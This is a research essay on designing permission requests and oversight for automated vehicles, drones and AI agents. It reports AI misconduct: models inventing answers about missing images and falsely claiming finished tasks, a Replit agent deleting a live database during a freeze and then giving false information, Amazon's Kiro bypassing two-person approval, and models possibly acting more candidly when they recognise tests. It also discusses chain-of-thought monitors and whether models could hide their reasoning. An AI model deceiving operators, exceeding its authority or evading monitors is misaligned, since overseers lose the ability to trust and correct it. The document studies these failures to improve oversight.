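The first approach worked when the system enforced the commitment. The "never" rules that Yan's participants wrote blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered. But the participants who wrote rules chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules and mostly chose "ask", which put the decision off. They may have been right to hesitate, since a strict rule can also block something they need.

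The evidence for having people judge each case first comes from outside permission systems. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once. People also liked them less, which would matter to a company whose users can turn the prompts off.

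The inspection drone could show its operator the camera picture and ask whether the river is visible, before it displays its own reading and its request to go on. This adds several seconds, so it suits a drone that can hover while it waits. It keeps the system from influencing the operator's answer, but the operator can still be wrong. In Austin, the remote agent answered an open question incorrectly, though nothing in the NTSB's release suggests that the car proposed an answer.

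### Planting test requests

Airport security has long tested officers by using software to add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real luggage. The software tells the officer afterwards that the weapon was not real. The tests are partly meant to counter people's well-known tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

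Reliable automation creates the same problem. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues had people supervise an automated monitoring system while doing two other tasks. People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and roughly 80% when its reliability kept changing. Designers are unlikely to make a system less reliable on purpose, but planted errors might keep people checking in a similar way.

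If one agent request in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 100 a day will meet a dangerous one about once every 20 working weeks. A planted request each week would give the developer 20 tests for each real danger, with immediate feedback on each. Anthropic's study shows that a company can do this safely, because approving the planted command ran nothing. But the study measured attention and did not try to improve it.

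The developer may learn to recognise the fakes by their style. Since about 20 in every 21 dangerous requests would be fake, they might also mistake a real one for a test, although that does no harm if they refuse it anyway. The method is poorly suited to a live emergency, where a false fault message would take up time the operator needs, so in that setting the tests belong in training. Patriot crews, for example, could have practised on friendly aircraft that the simulator had labelled as missiles.

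### Changing how much reasoning to show

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, used the convoy task described earlier to test directly whether giving reasons reduces complacency. A software agent proposed 18 route changes, 6 of which participants should have refused. The 60 participants also had to look out for threats and deal with messages from their commander. Each participant saw one of three kinds of message from the agent throughout.

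| Message | Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions refused (of 12) | Trust score (12–84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| With the reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason accepted far fewer bad suggestions and did not refuse reliably more of the good ones. They also trusted the agent least, so a designer who chose between these messages by users' ratings would have chosen the wrong one. Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think people found the age ambiguous and responded by leaving the decision to the agent.

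This result supports transparency more than the vehicle-choice experiments did, in which reasons did not reliably help people refuse bad advice. The difference may be due to the task, because the commander's messages sometimes contradicted the agent and a short reason gave participants something specific to compare with those messages. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency.

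Each session included only about an hour and a half of missions, and nobody's messages changed during it. The experiment therefore can't show whether varying the reasons from one request to the next would prevent habit. Research by Vance and colleagues on computer security warnings suggests that people keep noticing a warning for longer if its appearance changes. That would help keep operators reading the messages, but not necessarily checking them. A more promising version might keep routine requests short and add a reason only when the system's condition has changed, so that a longer message signals the change.

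### How long a remedy would have to last

Almost any new prompt will get attention for a while. A simple model of the share of bad requests that a person catches after $n$ prompts is

$$c(n) = c_\infty + (c_0 - c_\infty)\,e^{-n/k}$$

Here $c_0$ is the catch rate at the start, $c_\infty$ is the level at which it settles, and $k$ is a measure of how many prompts it takes for the habit to form. A redesign that helps only because it is new raises $c_0$ but leaves $c_\infty$ unchanged. To prevent the habit, a redesign has to keep $c_\infty$ close to $c_0$, and $c_0$ has to be high enough to be worth keeping. The catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5%, but those two averages are not enough to establish whether 5% is the final level.

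A useful trial would follow people for months as they work on their own projects. Researchers would randomly assign them to ordinary prompts or one of the remedies, and test each person several times with harmless planted requests to separate changes in habits from differences between people. They would also count refusals of sound requests. Occasionally, they would ask a person who had just answered a request what it would have done. People who can't say probably didn't read it, so this question would help distinguish them from people who understood the danger and approved the request anyway.

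If the true rate rose from 14% to 24%, a study would need about 240 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it, even if each person saw only one planted request. Five groups would need about 1,200 people, which is manageable and only slightly more than Anthropic recruited. The planted requests may themselves keep people alert, so each design would also need some participants who see their first planted request at the very end.

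If people using any of the designs still caught most of the bad requests after a thousand prompts, designers could reasonably rely on human approval as a safeguard. If the catch rate settled near 5% with every design, they would do better to work on automated checks and safe defaults, and to ask people only about things they care enough about to dispute.

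## Whether the system's account of itself can be believed

An operator who reads and checks every message still depends on the system to report its own condition. But a sensor fault can escape every check, an AI model can answer as if it had received an input that never arrived, and an agent can describe its own actions incorrectly.

### Faults the system cannot detect

A machine usually checks a sensor by comparing it with another one. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity $x$ with errors $b_1$ and $b_2$. Their readings differ by

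$$y_1 - y_2 = (x + b_1) - (x + b_2) = b_1 - b_2$$

Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's cancels out the true value, so the result shows only how far their errors differ. If both sensors have the same error, the difference is zero and the system reports that they agree. With a single sensor, like the one that could trigger MCAS on the 737 MAX, the system can't make this comparison.

Engineers often fit three sensors so that two good ones can outvote a bad one, but this fails if two go wrong together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar positions after it left Bilbao. The flight computers relied on the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was working. They treated the aircraft as close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

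Reliability engineers have a simple model for such shared causes. If each sensor fails with probability $q$, and a share $\beta$ of failures comes from a cause that affects both, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

Two independent sensors that each fail once in 1,000 flights would both fail on about one flight in a million. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, both fail on about 51 flights in a million, nearly always because of the shared cause. A different type of sensor therefore usually protects better than a second copy. Fog that blinds the inspection drone's camera will blind a spare camera too, but it won't affect a radio beacon.

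When a check cannot detect a certain fault, a message that the check found nothing gives the operator no information about that fault. Naming the check in the message can make this limit clear. For example, "Position from camera only, no second source" is more useful to a drone's operator than "Navigation normal".

### Questions about missing images

AI models that read both text and images often answer as if they had seen an image that nobody supplied. They do this even though a missing input should be easier to report than a false one, because simple software can tell whether a file has arrived.

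In August 2025, OpenAI described a test of whether its models admit that an input or tool is missing or broken. The test appears in the system card for GPT-5, its public report on the model's safety. OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its older o3 model responded deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. When a web-browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks that were impossible to complete, for example because a tool returned errors or the request left out an image, and had rewarded it for saying so.

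The improvement did not last. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 tried to answer 88.8% of the questions with missing images when the prompt had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI explained that the newer model prioritised following the format over declining to answer. That can only be part of the reason, since GPT-5.2 also answered 54% of the time under looser rules, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.1. The results for broken browsing tools barely changed.

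A form that accepts only "yes" or "no" is also a strict output rule, so a designer who wants a model to report a missing image should let it answer "unknown".

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies with questions about nonexistent images in 20 subject areas. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in model testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a diagnosis of melanoma, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

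The newest models vary widely. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory results, with and without the images. When the images were removed, the models reported this and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of cases.

| Model | Withheld an answer when the image was missing | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|---|
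| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 3.0% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most accurate of the 28 models when it had the images, but one of the least likely to withhold an answer when they were missing. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's skill that it will report a missing input. The scoring favoured guessing, because it counted a refusal as wrong and a lucky guess as right.

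These rates probably understate how often the models recognised the problem. The prompt asked for an answer, and a guess with a warning about the missing image counted as an answer. Claude's safety filters also blocked some responses, and these did not count as reports of a missing image. Han and most of the other researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models tested, although its models did not do especially well.

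The same model can behave very differently on different types of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 4, when given no image, declined to answer 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 object-counting questions. Three other open models never declined. A developer who tested Gemma only on spatial questions would have concluded that it nearly always reports a missing image.

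### Why models fill the gap

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. During training, a model gets a penalty, or loss, according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher average loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is

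$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side measures how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. If most answers are predictable from the question, a model loses very little by ignoring the image. The usual training data also contain no examples with missing images, so training doesn't teach the model how to respond when an image is missing.

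Ahmed and colleagues trained models on four versions of each question, with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type, or an unrelated image. The correct response to the last three was to decline to answer. Before this training, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image as if the image were valid. Afterwards they did so for 3% to 18%. Training them to refuse in general did not have this effect.

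The models still had the most trouble with images that were wrong but of the right type. For a vehicle or drone, such an image could be an old frame from the same camera or a picture of the next street. The models were also fairly small, and the training has not yet been tried on the largest ones.

The training also made models decline some valid images. Across four training runs of one model, the share declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 images were invalid, the operator would receive about 350 to 2,500 unnecessary reports and at most 100 real ones.

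### How well stated certainty matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

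Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, requires models to give their confidence with each answer. The first models tested, in early 2025, got fewer than one in ten questions right, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so those figures are out of date. Han and colleagues still describe language models as poorly calibrated in 2026, but they cite earlier work for this, and their own test did not require models to state their confidence.

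Training may be part of the cause. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a model can learn to sound more certain than its reasoning justifies, because a grader that makes mistakes sometimes gives a confident answer a high reward. If so, a model's stated confidence partly reflects what its graders rewarded.

A low average calibration error can also hide large errors in the cases that matter most to an operator. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, and its image input is missing in 5% of cases. It is right 90% of the time with an image and 30% of the time without one. Its overall accuracy is 87%, so its overall calibration error is three points, but the error is 60 points when the image is missing. A developer should therefore measure calibration separately for each degraded state.

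Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 became less accurate when the prompt stated that there was no image and asked it to guess. They suggest that it was answering more cautiously. The upload component should therefore notify the model, as well as the operator, when an image fails to arrive.

### When the summary differs from the action

An agent that has all its inputs can also misreport what it did. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it had not. The company had another model look for such cases in ordinary use by reading the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it replies. This monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In the December 2025 update, the rates were 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2.

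These rates cover several kinds of deception, including invented citations, overconfident answers and false reports of which tools the model ran. They come mostly from ordinary conversations, so an agent that asks for permission could mislead more or less often. But if 1.6% of an agent's messages were misleading, an operator who received 100 messages a day would see one or two misleading ones. People rarely notice when an agent misleads them, so a false summary is likely to go unchallenged.

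An agent can give a true and a false report about the same event. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents involving AI agents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then correctly reported that it had done so without permission. The company's founder, Jason Lemkin, wrote at the time that the agent had also told him the data could not be restored, which was wrong. The agent's admission was therefore no reason to trust what it said next.

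### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should make clear when its answer is incomplete and express uncertainty that could matter to the user. For longer autonomous work, it says the model should stay within an agreed scope, which includes the side effects the user is willing to accept.

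Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to be truthful, to convey as much confidence as the evidence supports, and to volunteer information the user would want. It says that handing over a weaker result while pretending otherwise is dishonest. If Claude lacks a permission or a test fails, the constitution warns it against persuading itself that the limit does not apply. Claude may simply report that it sees no way to do the task as specified.

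Both documents therefore favour an honest report of failure over a false claim of success. They also discourage needless interruptions, and it is hard to train a model to meet both aims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers unnecessary requests for confirmation in its evaluations of deceptive behaviour. OpenAI also trained that model to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation while using a computer. Developers can adjust the policy for their own products and test the model against it.

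OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions when a user does not reply, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This default is reasonable, but it depends on the model identifying which decisions are consequential.

An agent can also misjudge its authority because its access is badly configured. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe another incident, in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person approval required for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed the access settings, not the AI. In either case, an agent that reported only what its access allowed would have overstated its authority.

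### Whether models comply

*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, September 2026) compared what agents planned to do and say with how they assessed the situation when asked. The study tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on twelve simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering emergency patients and monitoring people at a sleep clinic. Each model did each task five times, for 120 runs. In each run, conditions worsened in three stages, with new technical faults, distressed patients and staff shortages. At every stage, the model wrote an action plan, which included what it would tell people, and an internal assessment.

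The agents admitted more limits as conditions got worse, but mainly in the assessments. At the worst stage, 62 of the 120 assessments included a limit on what the agent could do, compared with 34 of the plans. So in at least 28 runs, the agent mentioned such a limit in the assessment but left it out of the plan. Bai and colleagues also counted statements about what the agent could not or was not authorised to do, including deferrals to a qualified person. These appeared in 68 assessments and 44 plans.

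All 120 plans involved human support by the worst stage, and the agent expressed urgency in 102. But only 62 included a concrete request to a particular person or team, and in 49 the agent went beyond its role. In one of these, a registration agent gave first-aid instructions to a patient with a bleeding hand. That may have been the right thing to do, but the researchers did not judge whether it was.

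The study suggests that an agent can state its limits accurately and still leave them out of the message people receive. A designer could add a required field for limits to that message. The gap is not proof of concealment, though. A nurse called to take over may not need a list of the agent's limits, and the agent wrote the assessment because the researchers asked for it, so it may not reflect how the model reached its plan. The agents also only wrote text and never carried out their plans.

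Developers have still not solved the problem of keeping systems within their limits. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests did catch the problem before release.

Passing such tests would not prove that a model is reliable, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises readers to consider, among other things, evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. A model that recognises a test might be more candid during it than at work.

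### Taking the facts from a recorder

One remedy is to base the notification as little as possible on the system's own account. The monitor in the agent-approval study worked this way. Similarly, air accident investigators use flight recorders as well as the crew's memories.

An operator can also use a recorder of this kind to check an agent's claim that it finished a task, if the recorder logs the result of each command and the message shows that log next to the agent's explanation. For example, the operator could see that the agent reported a backup as complete when the log shows that the backup command ended in an error.

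The message also needs a way to report that a result is unknown. Suppose the recorder lost its connection while the backup was running. The operator can tell what to check from "Backup result unknown: no record from 14:02 to 14:05", but could mistake a blank field for good news. For images, the recorder can log which camera took each picture and when. If those labels are right, they would reveal the old frames and mixed-up pictures that were hardest for Ahmed and colleagues' models.

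Recorders cost money, and on a drone a second position source also adds weight and uses battery power. The demand on the operator's attention may be a bigger problem. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and the record is incomplete for 5% of them, the operator gets ten unknowns a day, most of them probably harmless. Treating every unknown as a refusal would spare the operator from reviewing them, but in the agent-approval study it also stopped legitimate work.

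Independent records can also be wrong or incomplete. A flight recorder that works correctly will still store a false reading from a frozen sensor. A log of an agent's actions misses anything the agent does through an unmonitored route, and an agent that can edit the log can change the evidence. The log also shows that an agent sent a file, but not whether the user would have wanted it to.

A log of actions also cannot show why an agent acted. The closest available record is the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor caught about 84% of deceptive responses in an internal test set, but about one in five of its flags was wrong. GPT-5.4 also seems poor at disguising its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to alter its chain of thought in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases where the text was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI cautions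 that later models may become better at hiding their reasoning. The model also writes the chain of thought itself, so this record is less independent than a log of commands.

### Measuring what a self-report is worth

Developers could measure how much operators should rely on a system's reports about itself. With $h$ again as the hit rate and $f$ as the false-alarm rate, the odds of a fault change as follows when the system reports nothing:

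$$\text{odds after silence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-h}{1-f}$$

Suppose one image in 100 is missing and a model never falsely reports a missing image. If it reported missing images as often as GPT-6 Astra withheld answers in Han and colleagues' test, getting no report would lower the chance of a missing image from 1% to about 0.5%. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate, the chance would barely change. If a model instead reported 97% of missing images and made false reports 3.5% of the time, getting no report would lower the chance to about 0.03%.

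A good trial would estimate $h$ and $f$ separately for each kind of fault, because Gemma's results show that estimates for one kind can be a poor guide to another. Researchers would randomly introduce faults, including frozen sensors, missing images, old images, broken tools and withdrawn permissions, into a working system and keep an independent log of what happened. The tests would have to look like ordinary work, so that a model could not recognise them and become more candid. Only half of the messages would offer "unknown" as an answer, to measure how much of the problem comes from the form.

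Such a trial would have to be large. If a system reports every fault in $n$ independent tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For each kind of fault, showing that the system misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 tests without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Until a system has passed such a trial, designers can treat its reports of problems differently from its reports that all is well. A drone's report that it can't rely on its position can be enough to reduce its authority immediately, because a false report usually causes only a delay. But a report that its position is sound should not be enough on its own to let it continue over a forest.

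## Writing the authorisation request: what it must contain

An authorisation request should let the operator weigh the chance that an action is safe against the consequences of each possible mistake. A truthful request can still fail to do this if its designer leaves out a consequence, a deadline or even the action itself. The calculation behind the decision shows which facts the operator needs.

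### When to permit an action

Let $p$ be the chance that the proposed action is safe. An operator who permits an unsafe action causes a loss $L$, and one who refuses a safe action makes the system wait for nothing, at a cost $G$. On average, permitting costs $(1-p)L$ and refusing costs $pG$, so the operator should permit the action only when

$$(1-p)L < pG \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

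For a car that wants to pass a school bus, suppose $L = 1{,}000$ and $G = 1$. The threshold is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. All figures in this example are illustrative. $L$ can be this high even if most illegal passes harm nobody, as in Austin. If one pass in 10,000 hit a child, setting $L = 1{,}000$ would mean counting that harm as equivalent to ten million needless waits.

Now suppose the signals are as likely to be on as off, and a remote agent answers wrongly 2% of the time. A "No" is 49 times as likely when the signals are off (98%) as when they are on (2%), so it raises the odds that passing is safe from even to 49 to 1, a 98% chance. The threshold requires odds of 1,000 to 1, so the car should wait. Going would cause an average loss of 20, and waiting about 1. A "Yes" would also keep the car waiting, so asking this one agent can't change what the car should do.

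Other assumptions give different results.

| Situation | Chance that passing is safe after "No" | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, even odds beforehand | 98.0% | 99.9% | Wait |
| The same, but $L$ is only 100 | 98.0% | 99.0% | Wait |
| A second agent independently answers "No" | 99.96% | 99.9% | Go |
| One agent, and the car was already 99% sure | 99.98% | 99.9% | Go |
| One agent, with an ambulance stuck behind the car ($G = 100$) | 98.0% | 90.9% | Go |

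The second agent helps only if the two agents make mistakes for different reasons. If just 5% of each agent's mistakes come from something that misleads both, such as a bad camera angle, the odds fall from about 2,400:1 to about 700:1, and the car should still wait.

The odds before the agent answers probably vary widely from request to request. Waymo wrote in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that its cars may ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed. An agent who sees the same wording every time can't tell a routine confirmation from a real doubt. The 99.98% in the table is also probably too high, because the car's reading and the agent's answer depend on the same cameras.

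Waiting can also do harm. The recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA describes features that stop its cars from impeding priority vehicles. An ambulance that needs to get past is a good reason to raise $G$. But the recalled software sometimes acted as if waiting would do serious harm when the school bus was not trying to move.

The formula treats waiting as final, but a car that waits can look again 20 seconds later, so waiting is better than the formula implies. Since no agent can do these calculations while watching a street, a designer can do them in advance and program the car to require a second answer, or to wait, whenever one answer can't be enough.

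### The eight fields

The operator needs information about $p$, $L$ and $G$, and must know exactly which action they apply to. The table shows eight completed fields for the inspection drone, which has lost satellite positioning and is requesting authorisation to cross a forest.

| Field | The drone's message | Decision it changes | When only seconds remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Satellite positioning lost at 14:02 | Whether to keep relying on the drone as before | Cut to a few words |
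| What the system may still do alone | May hover or land, may not enter the forest | Whether the operator has to act to prevent something | Leave to training |
| Which inputs are doubtful, and why | Position from camera only, few landmarks over trees | Whether to check the drone's reading | Keep the input, drop the reason |
| Exact action proposed | Cross 800 m of forest at a height of 60 m | What the permission covers | Keep |
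| Worst plausible result, and whether anyone can undo it | Could hit a power line, cannot be undone | How sure the operator must be | Keep |
| Safe default | Lands in the field below | Whether the operator can stay silent while unsure | Drop if it is always the same |
| Time left | 40 seconds | Whether there is time to check | Show as a countdown |
| How to check the key fact | Live camera: is the river on the left? | Which evidence to use | Show the picture, drop the instruction |

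The first field should name the lost ability rather than use a label such as "alternate law". The evidence for this field comes from accidents and from simulator studies in which pilots missed changes. Those studies show that being unaware of a change is dangerous, but they did not test whether naming the lost ability in a message would help.

The second field is about authority and rests on judgement. An operator can take time to answer if they correctly believe that the drone won't enter the forest without permission, but if they are wrong, taking time could be the worst choice.

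Information about doubtful inputs has the best experimental support. It helped pilots in the icing study. In the convoy study, a short reason helped people, but it stopped helping when the display also showed the age of the information. The reason should therefore be something the operator can compare directly with other evidence.

Some experimental evidence supports stating the exact action. In the agent-approval study, people who saw the exact details approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw a plain prompt, although the groups were small. The buttons should also name their effects, because "Cross forest" and "Land here" are harder to misunderstand than "Yes" and "No".

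The request should state the worst plausible result so that the operator can judge how large $L$ is. Almost any drone flight could kill someone, and operators would soon ignore a message that mentioned death every time, so a reasonable rule is to state the worst result that the current fault makes noticeably more likely. If the operator can undo the result, $L$ is smaller and they need less certainty. The ledger screen in the agent-approval study included a consequence, but it also differed in several other ways, so the benefit of stating the consequence alone is unknown.

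The case for including the safe default and the time left rests mostly on judgement, although drivers in the take-over studies responded more slowly when they had more time. This suggests that operators would use extra seconds if they knew they had them. A designer can put both fields in one line, such as "Lands in 40 seconds if no answer".

The suggested check also rests on judgement, and it should use evidence that does not depend on the doubtful input. The operator can compare the live picture with a printed map. The drone's own map would be a poor choice, because the drone uses the doubtful reading to plot its position there.

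FAA (2013) guidance allows a time-critical cockpit warning to consist of one word, such as "WINDSHEAR", or a graphic. This works because crews have practised one response to it. The right answer to an authorisation request can be yes or no, so the request needs to include at least the proposed action and some evidence for judging it. If the operator has no time to look at any evidence, the system should use its safe default and inform the operator afterwards.

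### The school bus prompt in 5 and 30 seconds

The Austin prompt was "is this a school bus with active signals?" A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals, and the last of these is no reason to pass.

A version for 5 seconds would appear beside a live, enlarged view of the bus:

> Pass stopped bus? If unsure, STAY.
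>
> Buttons: "GO: lights off, arms in" and "STAY"

The agent can read these 12 words in about 3 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds for the picture. The picture should be a video, because a still image can catch a flashing light while it is off.

With 30 seconds, all eight fields fit. The reason in the third line is invented:

> The car has stopped. The bus ahead may be loading children, and the car will not pass it without your permission. Traffic blocked the car's view, so it cannot determine whether the bus's red lights are on. If you answer GO, the car will pass the bus now and could hit a child. If you answer STAY or UNSURE, or do not answer, it will wait and repeat this request. There is no deadline. Replay the last 10 seconds and look for red lights and stop arms. Ignore what other drivers do.

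These 74 words take about 18 seconds to read, which leaves just enough time for the replay and an answer. An agent who sees the prompt several times a day will stop reading the lines that never change, so those lines could move into training once the agent knows them. The short version suits cases where the decision must be made before the car reaches the bus, but the Austin car was standing still and could have used the longer one.

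The second line of the longer version makes a promise about the car that Waymo might have to change its software to keep. According to the company's letter, a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice, and it usually resolves the question before an agent answers. If the car could decide by itself to pass the bus, the line would be false. The promise to wait and ask again could be false for the same reason.

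By the earlier calculation, one "GO" would not be enough, so the car would also have to send the prompt to a second agent. No experiment supports either version as a whole, and neither would help an agent whose video did not show the lights.

### What the agent in Novi may have seen

The NTSB has not published what was on the agent's screen. According to its account, the Waymo was in the left eastbound lane, facing the bus, whose stop arms extended towards the middle of the road. Three cars had passed through the lane between them shortly before the Waymo sent its prompt, but they could still have hidden the arms in any footage the agent replayed. That footage might also have shown the bus's lights clearly.

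Waymo has described the tools its agents can use, but has not said which ones this agent opened. It told Senator Markey in a letter that agents' advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request, including transmission time. If this agent's response time was typical, the agent may not have had time to replay much video.

The missing facts were probably recorded. Waymo told the senator that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and it is a party to the NTSB investigation. The bus carried several outside cameras, whose footage can show when its signals were on but not what the agent saw. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months.

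The most useful detail about the wording of prompts would be the list of answers the agent could choose from. If the only choices were "Yes" and "No", an agent who could not see the signals had no accurate answer.

### What rules and standards require

Existing requirements cover some of the eight fields much better than others. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the FAA and the International Organization for Standardization. They sorted these requirements into 21 kinds, then tested the scheme on another 448 from 19 sources. The table roughly matches some of these kinds to the fields.

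| Field | Closest kind of requirement | First 361 | Next 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Showing system status | 35 | 40 |
| What changed | Announcing mode changes | 10 | 6 |
| What the system may do alone | Dividing responsibilities | 13 | 16 |
| Doubtful inputs | Reporting the limits of a decision aid | 3 | 0 |
| Worst plausible result | Explaining advice and its consequences | 23 | 23 |
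| Safe default | Entering a safe mode | 18 | 8 |
| Time left and how to check | Recovering from failure | 11 | 1 |

Very few sources require a decision aid to report that a problem is beyond it. The second collection contained no such requirements, though at the first collection's rate it would have contained about four. Mavridou and colleagues see a real gap in how designers specify what happens at failure, restart and handover. The choice of sources may explain part of it. For example, manufacturing supplied 164 of the 448 requirements, and most of its safety requirements concern the layout of the workspace. The counts also do not show how strictly anyone enforces a requirement.

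NASA's standard requires a robot to report its expected future state, such as whether the battery will last the distance, and the uncertainty about it. An FAA design standard requires early warning of a failure, timed by how long the user will need to adjust. This is close to the authorisation request's field for time left.

FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires flight-deck alerts to inform the crew clearly and to disappear when their cause does. Applied to remote assistance, the second requirement would mean withdrawing a question as soon as the car has resolved it without help. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, counts a failure flag on the main flight display as an alert under the same rule, so crews must also be able to understand a message about a doubtful instrument. Pilots get the information in most of the remaining fields from checklists and training.

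Nuclear control rooms split the information in a similar way. NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing control-room designs, pairs alarms with written response procedures. A procedure lists the source of the alarm, its likely causes, the operator's immediate actions, and the automatic plant actions that the operator should then verify. Together, the two supply most of the eight fields, but only to someone who has practised the procedure or has time to read it.

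Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. It does not list what a message to those people must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other physical features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The threshold calculation would lead to a similar requirement. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 would not directly govern a robotaxi's prompts.

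US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires the controls of autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive leaves the content of the request for input to the designers.

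Such rules should be stricter when nobody else can catch a mistake. Senator Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs far more rigorous safeguards when a car has no safety driver. In Austin, nobody in the car could have braked after the wrong answer.

### What commercial AI agents show

Requests from AI agents need most of the same fields. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They gave chatbots access to a test Gmail account and desktop agents access to a folder, then assigned tasks under each permission setting. Afterwards, they withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

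The clearest problems concerned what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic's Claude chatbot has three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked Claude why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. That may be true, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

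Creating the draft may well have been the right decision. The user had asked for it and could delete it, so $L$ was small. If $L$ and $G$ were equal, a 50% chance that the user wanted the draft would be enough to justify creating it. The setting was still misleading, because someone who chose "Needs approval" would expect a prompt every time.

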